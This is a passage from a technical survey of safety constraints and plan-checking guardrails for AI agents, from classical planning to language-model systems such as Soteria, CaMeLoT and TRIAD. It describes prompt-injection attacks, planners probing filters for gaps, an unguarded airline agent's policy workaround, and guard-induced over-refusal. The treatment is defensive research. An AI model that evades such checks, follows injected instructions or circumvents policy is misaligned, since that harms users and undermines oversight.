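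### Cleaning up afterwards

Some disturbances are acceptable if they are temporary. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress files, and the user minds only if they stay uncompressed. For these cases, Weld and Etzioni define restore($C$), which looks only at the final state $W_n$. If $G$ is the goal, a plan satisfies restore($C$) when, for every $\theta$,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } (W_n \models C\theta \ \text{ or } \ G \models \neg C\theta)$$

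The last part makes an exception for changes that the goal itself requires, such as when the user asks for an uncompressed file.

Dont-disturb constraints take priority over the goal, but the goal takes priority over restore constraints. If the agent can reach the goal only by leaving a restore constraint unsatisfied, it still pursues the goal.

The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness. Then it goes through the plan's actions, adds a cleanup goal for each thing they would disturb, and tries to extend the plan to meet those goals. It has to check the cleanup actions too, because wiping a counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor. If it runs out of ways to meet a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and moves on to the next.

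This method can miss a tidy plan. Suppose the disk agent can copy files back from tape, and the user adds a restore constraint that paper.tex should end up on the disk. The first phase might archive paper.tex and delete it, since that takes two steps, the same as deleting the log and the cache. Copying paper.tex back would fill the disk again. The second phase does not reconsider how the first one freed the space, so the planner drops the cleanup goal, even though deleting the log and the cache would have satisfied every goal and constraint.

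Weld and Etzioni point out this kind of failure. The planner could return to the first phase whenever a cleanup fails, but it might then have to try every way of reaching the goal. They report that this problem did not arise in the cases they investigated. They say this is because most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible, and cleaning up one thing rarely interferes with cleaning up another. If so, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan. Deleting a file without a backup is not reversible, so a dont-disturb constraint should protect paper.tex.

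### Assumptions and open problems

Like classical planning, the method assumes that the agent has complete information, that its actions have predictable effects and that nothing else changes the world. Weld and Etzioni also assume that the domain model contains no general laws from which a planner could infer indirect consequences, so each action's description must list every fact the action changes. If the description of emptying a folder omits that the files inside are deleted, the test finds no conflict and the agent may destroy the manuscript.

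Vermaelen and Holvoet relax the assumption that actions have predictable effects. They give each action one intended effect and a list of possible alternatives. The planner relies only on intended effects to reach the goal, but an action counts as safe only if all its possible effects are safe. In their example, a robot moves across a grid whose outer cells are dangerous, and a move to the right may drift one cell up or down. The robot may move right from the middle row, but not after it has drifted next to the edge, because a second drift could take it into a dangerous cell. Some cells allow no safe move, so the planner finds no complete policy unless the designer adds the assumption that the robot never starts from or enters those cells. The safety guarantee then holds only if that assumption is true.

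Weld and Etzioni also considered utility functions, but these would require the planner to search for the best plan. Another option was to make the agent prove, in a general logic of time, that each action is harmless, but such proofs take too much computation. A simpler agent that reacts to its surroundings without planning would need careful engineering for every goal, and would have to be re-engineered for every user with a different idea of harm.

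Weld and Etzioni's constraints do not deal with moderate use of resources. A cook has to break some eggs to make an omelette, but shouldn't break more than necessary. They suggest a constraint called min-consume, which would require the agent to use as little of a resource as possible. To satisfy it, however, the planner might have to examine every plan, which they were trying to avoid. They also leave open how to weigh one harm against another.

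Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction. The dont-disturb constraint does not cover this, so an agent does not violate it by doing nothing while a user deletes paper.tex. Weld and Etzioni call an agent "vigilant" if it prevents people from harming themselves, and they consider confirmation prompts before a user deletes all their files a primitive form of vigilance. They suggest that each constraint specify whether it covers the actions of the agent, a particular person or everyone.

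They then give several reasons this might work badly. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might undo changes they wanted or tidy up before they had finished. Users would probably find it extremely annoying. And an agent with incomplete information might neglect useful work to keep checking whether someone is about to do something dangerous.

### Constraints on the whole course of a plan

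Weld and Etzioni also looked at planners that accept goals about what happens over time, but considered them too slow. Eleven years later, Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, added such constraints to the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language of the international planning competitions. Their constraints apply to the sequence of states $s_0, \dots, s_n$ that a plan passes through. Two of them are especially useful for safety:

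- always $\varphi$ requires $\varphi$ to be true in every state, including the starting state $s_0$.
- sometime-before $\varphi\ \psi$ requires that, if $\varphi$ is true in a state $s_i$, then $\psi$ was true in some earlier state $s_j$, with $j < i$.

Others require that something happen at some point, happen at most once, or happen before a deadline.

*Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) lets designers include safety conditions, laws and operating procedures in the domain model as constraints, even though they are not physical limitations. Designers can then describe what the agent is able to do separately from what it is allowed to do. If they write a rule as a precondition instead, an engineer who reads it later cannot tell whether the action is impossible or merely forbidden. PDDL3 also has soft constraints, which a plan may break but incurs a penalty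 for breaking.

The choice of constraint matters even in the disk example. Suppose the agent can also erase the tape, and it plans to archive paper.tex, erase the tape and then delete the file.

| Rule | Archive, erase tape, delete | If a covered file was already lost at the start |
|---|---|---|
| dont-disturb (on disk or on tape) | forbidden | the agent carries on |
| always (on disk or on tape) | forbidden | no plan is valid |
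| sometime-before (gone, archived) | allowed | no plan is valid |

The sometime-before rule requires a file to be archived before it disappears. The copy only has to have existed at some earlier point, so the agent can destroy both the original and the copy. The always rule prevents this, but it makes every task unsolvable if even one file has already been lost. The dont-disturb rule also prevents the agent from destroying both copies, and it still allows tasks to be solved after an earlier loss.

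All of these rules concern states, but some are easier to express in terms of actions. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* proposes constraints on sequences of actions, such as requiring an agent to refuel a truck before driving it.

### Turning constraints into preconditions

Many planners do not support trajectory constraints. A compiler can translate a problem with constraints into an ordinary planning problem, which a standard planner can then solve. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, built such a compiler, TCORE, which relies on regression. The regression $R(\varphi, a)$ is the condition that must hold before action $a$ for $\varphi$ to hold after it. To compute it, the compiler replaces every fact $f$ in $\varphi$ with

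$$\Gamma_f(a) \lor (f \land \neg \Gamma_{\neg f}(a))$$

where $\Gamma_f(a)$ is the condition under which $a$ makes $f$ true, and $\Gamma_{\neg f}(a)$ the condition under which it makes $f$ false. In other words, $f$ is true afterwards if the action makes it true, or if it was true already and the action leaves it alone.

For an always constraint, the compiler adds $R(\varphi, a)$ to the preconditions of $a$. Let $\varphi$ say that paper.tex is on disk or on tape. Deleting paper.tex makes "on disk" false and does not affect "on tape", so the regression is simply archived(paper.tex). Doing this for each action gives the following preconditions:

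| Action | Added precondition |
|---|---|
| delete(paper.tex) | paper.tex is on tape |
| erase tape | paper.tex is on disk |
| archive(paper.tex) | none |
| delete(cache) | none |

A careful designer would write the first precondition by hand but might forget the second. For "always" constraints, forbidding an outcome therefore has the same effect inside the planner as strengthening preconditions, except that a program works out the preconditions and covers every action in the model.

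A sometime-before constraint depends on earlier states, so the compiler adds a fact that records whether $\psi$ has ever been true. Any action that makes $\psi$ true also sets this fact, and the agent may make $\varphi$ true only once the fact is set. For constraints that require something to happen, the compiler adds a similar fact to the goal. Bonassi and colleagues prove that the compiled problem has a solution exactly when the original does.

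In a comparison of six methods on 416 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, TCORE solved 311. The best rival compiler solved 235, and OPTIC, the best planner that handles the constraints directly, solved 228. TCORE did badly on one set of 98 problems, solving 22 while the rival compiler solved 58, because it first writes out every action for every combination of objects, and on several of these problems it did not finish that step.

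*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents two compilers, LiftedTCORE and LCC, that avoid writing out the combinations. On the paper's test problems, they produced an average of 7 and 8 actions respectively, while TCORE produced about 21,000. The planner still solved a similar number of the 280 problems with each compiler, 246 with LCC, 245 with TCORE and 238 with LiftedTCORE. TCORE did best on problems with hundreds of constraints, and a long list of safety rules might well produce that many.

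LCC adds the constraint to the preconditions of every action without regressing it first. The planner can still add a step that deletes the manuscript, but no action can follow it. Every complete plan must end with a special action, which catches any violation in the step before it. No complete plan therefore breaks the rule, but the planner detects each violation one step late. This delay is harmless if the agent waits for a complete plan before acting, but an agent that acted while still planning could delete the manuscript before the planner detected the violation.

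### Language models and trajectory constraints

A language model can read the same constraints in plain English, but nothing in the model enforces them. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models plan under such constraints. In one problem, an agent has to reach a red ball, which takes 4 actions without constraints. The constrained version requires the agent to leave a green door locked, visit a certain room and make sure a box ends up in another room. A classical planner found a 14-action route through two other doors. o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 all returned invalid plans. R1's plan broke the rule about the box, and the other two plans included actions that were impossible at that point, such as picking up a box that the agent was not facing.

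Performance fell as the number of constraints grew. On block-stacking puzzles, o3 found a shortest valid plan for 76% of problems with one constraint, 26% with five and none with ten. This was a severe test because it required the shortest plan and used program-generated constraints designed to make the problems harder. But most models also failed to find any valid plan for most problems with ten constraints. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

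In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used PDDL3 constraints to train language models. They wrote safety rules for each of four simple robot domains. In one, a robot must never carry anything with a particular gripper, and in another, a worker must tighten two nuts in a fixed order. OPTIC solved the constrained problems, and the plan checker VAL confirmed that the plans reached the goal and followed the rules.

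Training had two stages. The models first learned to reproduce the verified plans. In the second stage, a model wrote eight plans for each problem and VAL graded them. If $r_i$ is the reward for plan $i$ and $K$ the number of plans, the training signal for each plan was

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j$$

so the model became more likely to write plans that scored above the group's average. A successful plan earned 1 and an unreadable one −1. A plan that broke a safety rule earned between −0.9 and −0.6, one that attempted an impossible action between −0.6 and −0.3, and one that ran to the end but missed the goal between −0.4 and −0.1. Within each range, a plan earned more the further it got. Fan and colleagues say that the ranges never overlap, but the last two do, so an impossible action late in a plan can score better than a plan that achieves little of its goal. A plan that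 breaks a safety rule never scores better than either.

The results below are averages over 50 test problems in each domain.

| Stage | Qwen3-14B: safe and successful | Qwen3-14B: broke a safety rule | Llama-8B: safe and successful | Llama-8B: broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 11.5% | 0% | 4% |
| After copying plans | 87% | 4% | 72% | 6.5% |
| After graded practice | 95.5% | 0.5% | 85.5% | 2% |

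The untrained models broke few safety rules only because most of their plans failed before any rule could apply. Comparing the last two rows is more informative and suggests that graded practice made the models safer as well as more successful. Fan and colleagues also compared the trained models with GPT-5 Nano, a small commercial model with no special training. It solved 94% of the gripper problems but only 18% of the block-stacking ones.

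The test problems were small, with three to six blocks, for example, and came from the same four domains as the training problems, so the experiment does not show that a model can follow safety rules in a domain it has never seen. OPTIC had also already solved every test problem without breaking a rule. A language model would be more useful for problems that are too large for a planner. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 solved all 96 problems in a harder set, while OPTIC solved 53 with a limit of five minutes per problem. But GPT-5.2 is not one of the models they trained, which they say could not handle problems of that size.

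A trained model can also work from descriptions that a planner cannot read. When Fan and colleagues rewrote the problems in ordinary language, Qwen3-14B still succeeded on 84% of them, but 4% of its plans broke a safety rule, up from 0.5%. They also ran a block-stacking task on a real robot arm, where an unsafe sequence made the blocks collide and the trained model's plan did not. The unsafe sequence mirrored the plan of a classical solver that used an older version of PDDL without such constraints. The demonstration therefore shows that the rule is useful, but it is little evidence of whether a language model follows the rule better than a planner would.

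The constraints shaped what these models learned, but unlike constraints in a planner's search, they do not make an unsafe plan impossible. To get a guarantee, Fan and colleagues propose combining the trained model with SafePilot, a system that checks each plan and prompts the model for a new one if it finds an error. With SafePilot, the trained Qwen3-14B solved 97.5% of the problems in an average of 1.16 attempts. The untrained version solved only 25%, even with repeated attempts.

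## Checking the finished plan before it is carried out

A plan filter checks only the planner's output, so it works even when nobody can inspect the planner, as is usually the case with language models. Filters are also useful for classical planners. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020) notes that even well-understood planning algorithms can produce incorrect plans, and that nobody had yet fully verified a mainstream planner.

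Checking a plan is also much easier than finding one. The disk agent has six actions, so a planner may have to consider $6^n$ sequences of $n$ steps. The checker only has to apply the $n$ actions of one sequence in turn and test each resulting state against the safety rules. A program that does only this can be short enough for a person to read in full.

*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) gives this simplicity as the main reason to trust a plan that has passed such a check. It adds that the advantage shrinks as planning languages become richer. For example, when actions take time and overlap, the checker becomes a complicated program with its own mistakes. The paper therefore presents a checker with a machine-checked proof that it follows the language's definition.

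Rejecting a plan does little harm because the agent has not acted yet. If a check stops the agent halfway through, some files may already be gone. A filter can also enforce rules about what must happen later, such as a rule that the agent must read every backup after making it. Checking this rule requires the full plan, because the archive action alone does not show whether a reading step follows.

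### Simulation, proof and a second language model

If a plan is a fixed list of actions and the starting state is known, a program can simulate the plan in the domain model and determine whether it breaks a safety constraint. Zhang and colleagues chose this kind of check for their robot tasks because language-model judges can give inconsistent verdicts and physical simulators only work for particular environments.

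Simulation is less conclusive when a plan has branches. The disk agent might plan to look for a copy of paper.tex on tape and delete the original only if it finds one. A single simulated run covers one of these two cases, and a plan with many unknown values has too many cases to run them all. A proof covers every case by treating the unknown values as symbols. It requires the plan and the rules to be in a formal language, and it is only as reliable as the model of the tools.

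A second language model can read the plan and the user's request in ordinary language. It may notice a danger that no rule covers, but it can also miss one that a simple rule would have caught, and its verdict is not guaranteed to be correct.

### Explaining a rejection

Suppose the disk agent's filter requires every irreplaceable file to be on disk or on tape after each step. The planner first proposes delete(paper.tex), and the filter rejects it.

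If the filter returns no reason for rejecting a plan, the planner can rule out only that plan. Seven plans reach the goal at their second step, and four of them still destroy the only copy of the manuscript, for example by deleting the cache first. A planner that tries plans in order of length could submit all four before a safe one.

If the filter instead reports that paper.tex would be on neither disk nor tape after step 1, the planner can add archive(paper.tex) before that step and pass on its second attempt. The filter only has to report the broken rule and the step that broke it, not how to repair the plan. But the same information would also help a planner that was searching for gaps in the filter.

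### How many unsafe plans get through

Let $u$ be the share of the planner's plans that are unsafe, $m$ the rate of missed violations among unsafe plans, and $f$ the rate of false rejections among safe ones. The filter then accepts unsafe plans at the rate $um$ and safe plans at the rate $(1-u)(1-f)$, so the unsafe share of accepted plans is

$$\frac{um}{um + (1-u)(1-f)}$$

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 28% of the best planner's plans were dangerous. If $u$ is 28% and both error rates are 5%, then 280 of every 1,000 plans are unsafe and 720 are safe. The filter lets through 14 of the unsafe plans and 684 of the safe ones, so about 2% of the plans that pass (14 of 698) are unsafe.

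The share of accepted plans that are unsafe depends heavily on the planner. If an attacker can make 90% of its plans unsafe, the same filter accepts 45 unsafe plans and 95 safe ones, so the share is almost a third. False rejections have little effect on it. With $u$ back at 28%, raising $f$ from 5% to 20% increases the unsafe share only from 2.0% to 2.4%, although the filter then blocks 144 safe plans instead of 36.

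The formula also assumes that the planner does not search for plans that the filter misses. If it does, $m$ will be higher than the rate measured on ordinary plans.

### Soteria: proving that a plan follows the rules

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks plans by proof and returns the reason for each failure. It is meant for language-model agents that follow set procedures, such as an airline's customer-service agent.

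Before any tasks arrive, a language model reads the company's policy and the descriptions of the tools and drafts formal rules, which people then check and correct. A tool contract states what must be true of a tool's inputs and what will be true of its outputs. A policy specification restricts the sequence of tool calls. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it:

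$$\forall c{:}\,\text{Cancel}.\ \exists c'{:}\,\text{NoFlown}.\ \ c' \prec c \ \land\ c'.\text{rid} = c.\text{rid} \ \land\ c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

Every call that cancels a reservation must come after a call that checked the same reservation number and returned "true". Rules can also restrict where data comes from. For example, one rule requires the amount of a refund to come from a reservation lookup, so that the agent can't make it up.

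The planner, also a language model, writes its plan as a guarded transition system. This is a graph in which each node is a stage of the task and each arrow leads to a next stage, with at most one tool call per arrow. An arrow can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent may follow the arrow. The plan ends in an accepting state, where the task is done, or in a halting state, where the agent cannot safely continue.

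In the main example, a passenger asks to cancel reservation RES123. The policy, somewhat simplified, allows this within 24 hours of booking if no flight has been flown. The planner's first attempt has three stages:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel. Otherwise, tell the passenger that cancellation is not permitted.

Soteria runs three static checks on this plan, which means that it checks the plan without calling any tools. For each stage $s$, it builds a formula $\Sigma(s)$ that describes everything that could be true when the agent gets there, given the guards it has passed and the contracts of the tools it has called. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove the following:

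- *Tool contracts.* Every call must satisfy the tool's precondition. If the plan calls tool $a$ with inputs $v$ behind guard $g$, Dafny must prove $\Sigma(s) \land g \Rightarrow P_a(v)$, where $P_a$ is the precondition.
- *Progress.* The agent must be able to reach every stage and must never get stuck. At a stage with guards $g_1, \dots, g_n$, at least one must always be true, so $\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow (g_1 \lor \dots \lor g_n)$. The cancellation plan passes because "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case.
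- *Policy compliance.* The verifier keeps an imaginary log of each call's order, inputs and result, and of which tool outputs each value came from. Every policy specification must hold for this log at every end point of the plan, whichever path leads there.

The cancellation plan fails the third check because, on the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains a call to the cancelling tool but no check for flown flights. Soteria sends the broken rule back to the planner, which can add the missing step. The rule also requires the check to return "true", so the repaired plan needs another guard that allows the cancellation only when it does.

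If the planner still has no plan that passes every check after eight retries, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove the plan follows. The guarantee therefore comes from a monitor that runs while the agent acts, not from the static check.

Even a fully verified plan needs the monitor, because the language model carrying it out may depart from it. Before each tool call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the log of real calls and checks whether the result would break any rules. If it would, the monitor blocks the call, and the agent can consult the plan for another route. The monitor also stops the task if a tool's output violates the tool's contract, since the proofs relied on that contract. At the end of the task, it checks for unfinished duties.

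By default, the agent may make calls that are not in the plan if they don't break any rules. A stricter mode allows only planned calls. If the passenger also asks about a second reservation, the default mode lets the agent look it up, while the strict mode blocks the lookup.

### What the Soteria tests measured

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 computer tasks such as managing files and editing documents. They compared it with four alternatives. One relied on the written policy alone. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each action, AgentSpec checks actions against formal rules, and Agent Behavioral Contracts checks conditions as the agent runs.

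Soteria broke no rules in any task, while every alternative broke a rule in at least 7% of tasks for every model and benchmark. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule, first with the best alternative for each model and then with Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50 → 60 | 20 → 35 | 2 → 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 → 62 | 39 → 46 | 2 → 16 |
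| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 → 70 | 32 → 56 | 5 → 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 → 88 | 46 → 90 | 12 → 19 |

The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, and it came mostly from getting the agent to finish its tasks. Without a plan, the agent often gathered all the necessary information and then passed the customer to a human, and it made the required change to an order in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with 100% under Soteria.

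Soteria's planner also had a library of sub-plans, which are verified procedures for common jobs such as cancelling or refunding. The alternatives received the policy as text but no such library, so some of the gain may come from better instructions. The library did help with verification. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 planning rounds ended in a verified plan with the library, compared with 38 of 60 when the planner had to write every step itself.

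He and colleagues conclude that an agent can be made safer without becoming less useful. The airline and retail results support this, but the results on computer tasks are less clear. When tasks count as completed even if the agent broke a rule, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30% of the computer tasks with no guardrail and 19% with Soteria, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 16% to 9%. Most of the rules broken in the unguarded runs concerned procedure, such as reading a file back after writing it, so whether the guardrail was worth the lost tasks depends on how much those rules matter.

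The ablation adds Soteria's parts one at a time and covers two models on the airline tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed without a violation, then the percentage with no violation, whether or not they were completed.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with no checks | 44 / 74 | 32 / 54 |
| Adding static checks | 46 / 80 | 32 / 56 |
| Adding sub-plans | 50 / 80 | 38 / 58 |
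| Adding the run-time monitor | 60 / 100 | 62 / 100 |

Checking the plans made little difference by itself, and most of the improvement came from the monitor. Even with sub-plans, which let nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans pass the check, the agent broke a rule in 20% of tasks. The most likely explanation is that it did not follow its plans, and checking a plan helps only if the agent carries out the plan it submitted.

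The ablation does not test the monitor without plans, so it does not show how much the plans add. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, whose rules are translated from the same set and enforced at run time. When He and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini five times on the airline tasks, Soteria succeeded on 50.8% on average and AgentSpec on 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria was limited to three retries in these runs to save money. For this model, the evidence that verified plans improve success over run-time rules is weak, though AgentSpec still let through about four violations per run.

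### What 100% conformance leaves out

He and colleagues count a task as conformant if the agent broke none of the rules that the monitor enforces. A working monitor should score 100% on this measure with any set of rules, so the score does not show that the rules are complete. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. This is a sensible way to improve a system, but it makes the rules look more complete on these tasks than they would on new ones.

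The 24 airline rules that He and colleagues list seem to have a gap. In one of their own examples, an unguarded airline agent upgraded a passenger to business class to make a reservation eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. They call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, yet none of the rules appears to forbid it. The rules allow cabin changes, and they allow an agent to cancel a business-class reservation after checking that no flight has been flown. An agent that made the upgrade, looked up the reservation again and did that check could therefore cancel with a perfect conformance score.

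The rules for files would not protect the disk agent's manuscript either. One rule forbids the agent to delete files with certain extensions, including .docx, .pdf and .csv, but .tex is not on the list. The agent may therefore delete paper.tex with the file tool once it has listed a directory. Another rule blocks any terminal command that contains both "rm" (the name of the delete command) and a protected extension. As written, it would also block a harmless command such as "python format.py sales.csv", because "format" contains "rm".

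The proofs have limits too. They assume that the tool contracts describe the tools correctly, and Soteria rejects any plan that contains a loop.

### CaMeLoT: checking plans in temporal logic

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) also checks plans by proof, but mainly to defend against prompt injection. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that divides the work between two language models. One reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted material such as emails and has no access to tools. CaMeL labels each value with its source and checks those labels whenever the program calls a tool. CaMeLoT also checks the whole program before the first call.

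It translates the program into a finite-state machine, a list of points in the program with the possible moves between them. At each point, it records which tool the program calls, which tools it has already called, and whether the inputs come from a trusted source. It treats a value derived from several sources as only as trustworthy as the least trusted one. A model checker then checks whether the machine satisfies rules written in computation tree logic (CTL), a language for statements about possible futures. In CTL, $\mathbf{AG}\,p$ means that $p$ is true at every point on every path, and $\mathbf{AF}\,p$ means that every path eventually reaches a point where $p$ is true.

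For example, a plan might read the messages in a channel, ask the second model to find Bob's email address in them, and send a message to that address. An attacker could have planted a false address in the channel. The plan breaks the rule

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send message} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted})$$

and the model checker returns the sequence of steps that breaks it. CaMeLoT turns this into an explanation in plain language and asks the planner to try again.

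Small differences between CTL formulas can change which plans pass. For the disk agent, two natural ways to require a backup are

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{delete paper.tex} \Rightarrow \text{paper.tex already archived})$$

$$\mathbf{A}[\,\neg\,\text{delete paper.tex}\ \ \mathbf{U}\ \ \text{archive paper.tex}\,]$$

where $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". Both reject the plan that deletes the only copy. But "until" in CTL also requires the second event to happen at some point, so the second formula rejects the plan that deletes the log and the cache and leaves the manuscript alone. The first formula accepts it.

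Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for a set of office, travel and banking tasks. Most of the rest depend on facts known only when the agent acts, such as who can read a shared file at that moment, so CaMeL still has to check each call.

A further test ran CaMeLoT and CaMeL on 97 ordinary tasks with no attacks. In 22 cases, the plan did not do what the user wanted under either system. On the remaining 75, the two systems agreed 59 times, accepting 42 plans and blocking 17. CaMeLoT blocked 7 plans that CaMeL accepted, and accepted 9 that CaMeL blocked. Since there were no attacks, the 24 plans that CaMeLoT blocked are probably false rejections from the user's point of view, although they did break the rules as written. One cause is that CaMeLoT treats any value as untrusted if it can't determine the source in advance. For instance,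 either the user or somebody else may have written the description of a calendar event. The planner could not repair blocked plans in this test, so the rate of false rejections may be lower in practice.

A second experiment used a security analyst's workflow, with rules such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer and eventually closing every incident ticket. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not designed to express, so the result shows that checking a whole plan makes new kinds of rule possible. It does not show how often such rules would prevent harm.

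CaMeLoT can also turn the user's request into rules, which catch a plan that does nothing because of an injected instruction to stop. A language model picks requirements from a fixed set of forms, such as "this action must happen", and ordinary code translates them into CTL. The model identified exactly the right set of required changes for 85 of the 97 tasks.

CaMeLoT models plans in less detail than Soteria. It ignores the condition of an "if" and assumes that either path could be taken. It could check that an airline agent looks for flown flights before cancelling, but not that the agent cancels only when the result is "true". However, it accepts plans with loops. It also avoids the problem that weakened Soteria's static checks, because an interpreter executes the same program that CaMeLoT verified, and a language model cannot depart from it.

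### TRIAD: a language model that asks for revisions

Both of these systems need formal plans and rules. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called TRIAD that uses a second language model instead. The agent explains in a sentence or two what it intends to do next and proposes a tool call, and the second model, Tri-Guard, reviews both before the call runs. TRIAD repeats this at every step, so it lies between a plan filter and a check on single actions.

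Tri-Guard gives one of three answers. "Proceed" lets the call run, and "refuse" ends the task. "Update" sends the agent written feedback about the user's intention, the mistake in its reasoning and the danger of the proposed action, and asks for a new proposal. If the disk agent proposed to delete paper.tex, a useful update would say that no copy exists and suggest making one. TRIAD stops the task after three unsuccessful reviews of the same step. This is rare, since 93% of updates led to a final decision at the next review.

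The middle answer is meant for tasks that are only partly harmful, such as a reasonable request combined with a prompt injection. Sun and colleagues found that existing guard models caught 59% of such attacks on average. With $m$ at 41%, $u$ still at 28% and $f$ still at 5%, the formula above gives an unsafe share of about 14.5%. Even when a guard detected an attack, its warning stopped fewer than 38% of the attacks, and the agent finished the user's own task less than 3% of the time.

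To train Tri-Guard, Sun and colleagues collected 5,288 agent tasks, some ordinary, some containing injected instructions and some harmful from the start. They recorded agents attempting the tasks, had GPT-5.4 write feedback, and discarded any feedback whose verdict did not match the known answer. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, on the results.

The main test combined 51 ordinary tasks with 40 malicious instructions, placed either in the user's request or in the output of a tool. These are averages over four agents and both kinds of attack:

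| Guard | Attack succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 28% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 5% | 26% | 57% |
| Tri-Guard | 10% | 69% | 20% |

The untrained model blocked more attacks than Tri-Guard, but mostly by making the agent give up. Training it to ask for revisions more than doubled the number of completed tasks but also roughly doubled the number of successful attacks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that a larger guard model and more training data might improve it.

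Tri-Guard also makes agents refuse ordinary requests more often. On a separate set of harmless tasks, the four agents refused between 0% and 4% without a guard and between 12% and 19% with Tri-Guard. With one agent, the reviews raised the average time per step from 1.9 to 7 seconds. Tri-Guard reads the same messages and tool outputs as the agent, so it is exposed to the same injected text. The attacks in these tests used a few fixed phrasings, such as telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions, so the 10% figure may not hold against an attacker who also tries to fool the guard.

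## Checking each action as the agent acts

A plan that passes every check can still go wrong when the agent carries it out. Suppose the disk agent submits the harmless plan that archives paper.tex to tape and then deletes it. A filter accepts the plan, and the agent makes the copy. Then another program's nightly job erases the tape. The agent's next step would then destroy the only copy of the manuscript. A check just before the deletion would detect that the tape is empty and prevent the deletion.

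Other agents have no plan to submit. A reinforcement learning agent, for example, tries many actions at random during training to find out what they do. It is most likely to cause damage early on, when it has learned least. A safety guarantee for such an agent has to hold at every step, however little the agent has learned.

An action can make an accident unavoidable several steps before it happens. A check that predicts only the result of the next action, and blocks the action if that result is forbidden, can therefore intervene too late to prevent the accident.

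### The car and the cliff

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. A version with whole numbers shows how far ahead a check must look. The car has speed $v$, and $d$ cells of road remain in front of it. At each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 (never going below 0) and then moves forward as many cells as its new speed. If it brakes at every step, it covers

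$$(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

cells before it stops, so it can still stop only if $v(v-1)/2 \le d$. At speed 4 with 10 cells left, it has three choices:

| Choice | New speed | Road left | Road needed to stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake | 3 | 7 | 3 | allow |
| hold speed | 4 | 6 | 6 | allow |
| accelerate | 5 | 5 | 10 | block |

Accelerating leaves 5 cells of road, so the car doesn't fall immediately. But even if it then brakes as hard as it can, it moves 4 cells on the next step and has to move 3 on the step after that, with only 1 cell left. A check that looks only one or two steps ahead would therefore allow the car to accelerate. At higher speeds, a fall can become unavoidable even more steps in advance, so no fixed number of steps is enough for every speed.

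Holding speed is safe, but it leaves no slack, so the car then has to brake at every step until it stops.

### How to compute a shield

A shield avoids having to choose how far to look ahead by working out in advance all the situations from which the agent can stay safe forever. Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out at all times. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy, but it is not told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

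The designer first turns the specification into a safety automaton, a finite set of states with a rule for moving between them based on what the agent observes and does. The states record only what is needed to check the specification, such as the valve's present setting and how recently it changed. A run of the system satisfies the specification if the automaton stays in its safe states. Software can build the automaton from a formula in linear temporal logic, such as $G(\text{level} > 0)$, which means that the level is always above zero.

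A second automaton, the abstraction, describes how the environment can respond. It may be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must allow everything the real environment can do. For the tank, it tracks the water level and the possible flows. It leaves out the heater because energy use does not affect safety.

The two automata together define a safety game between the environment and the agent. A position is a pair of states, one from each automaton. In each turn, the environment picks the next observation, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the specification's automaton leaves its safe states while the environment behaves as the abstraction describes. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case and does not imply that the environment is hostile. The game for the water tank has 602 positions.

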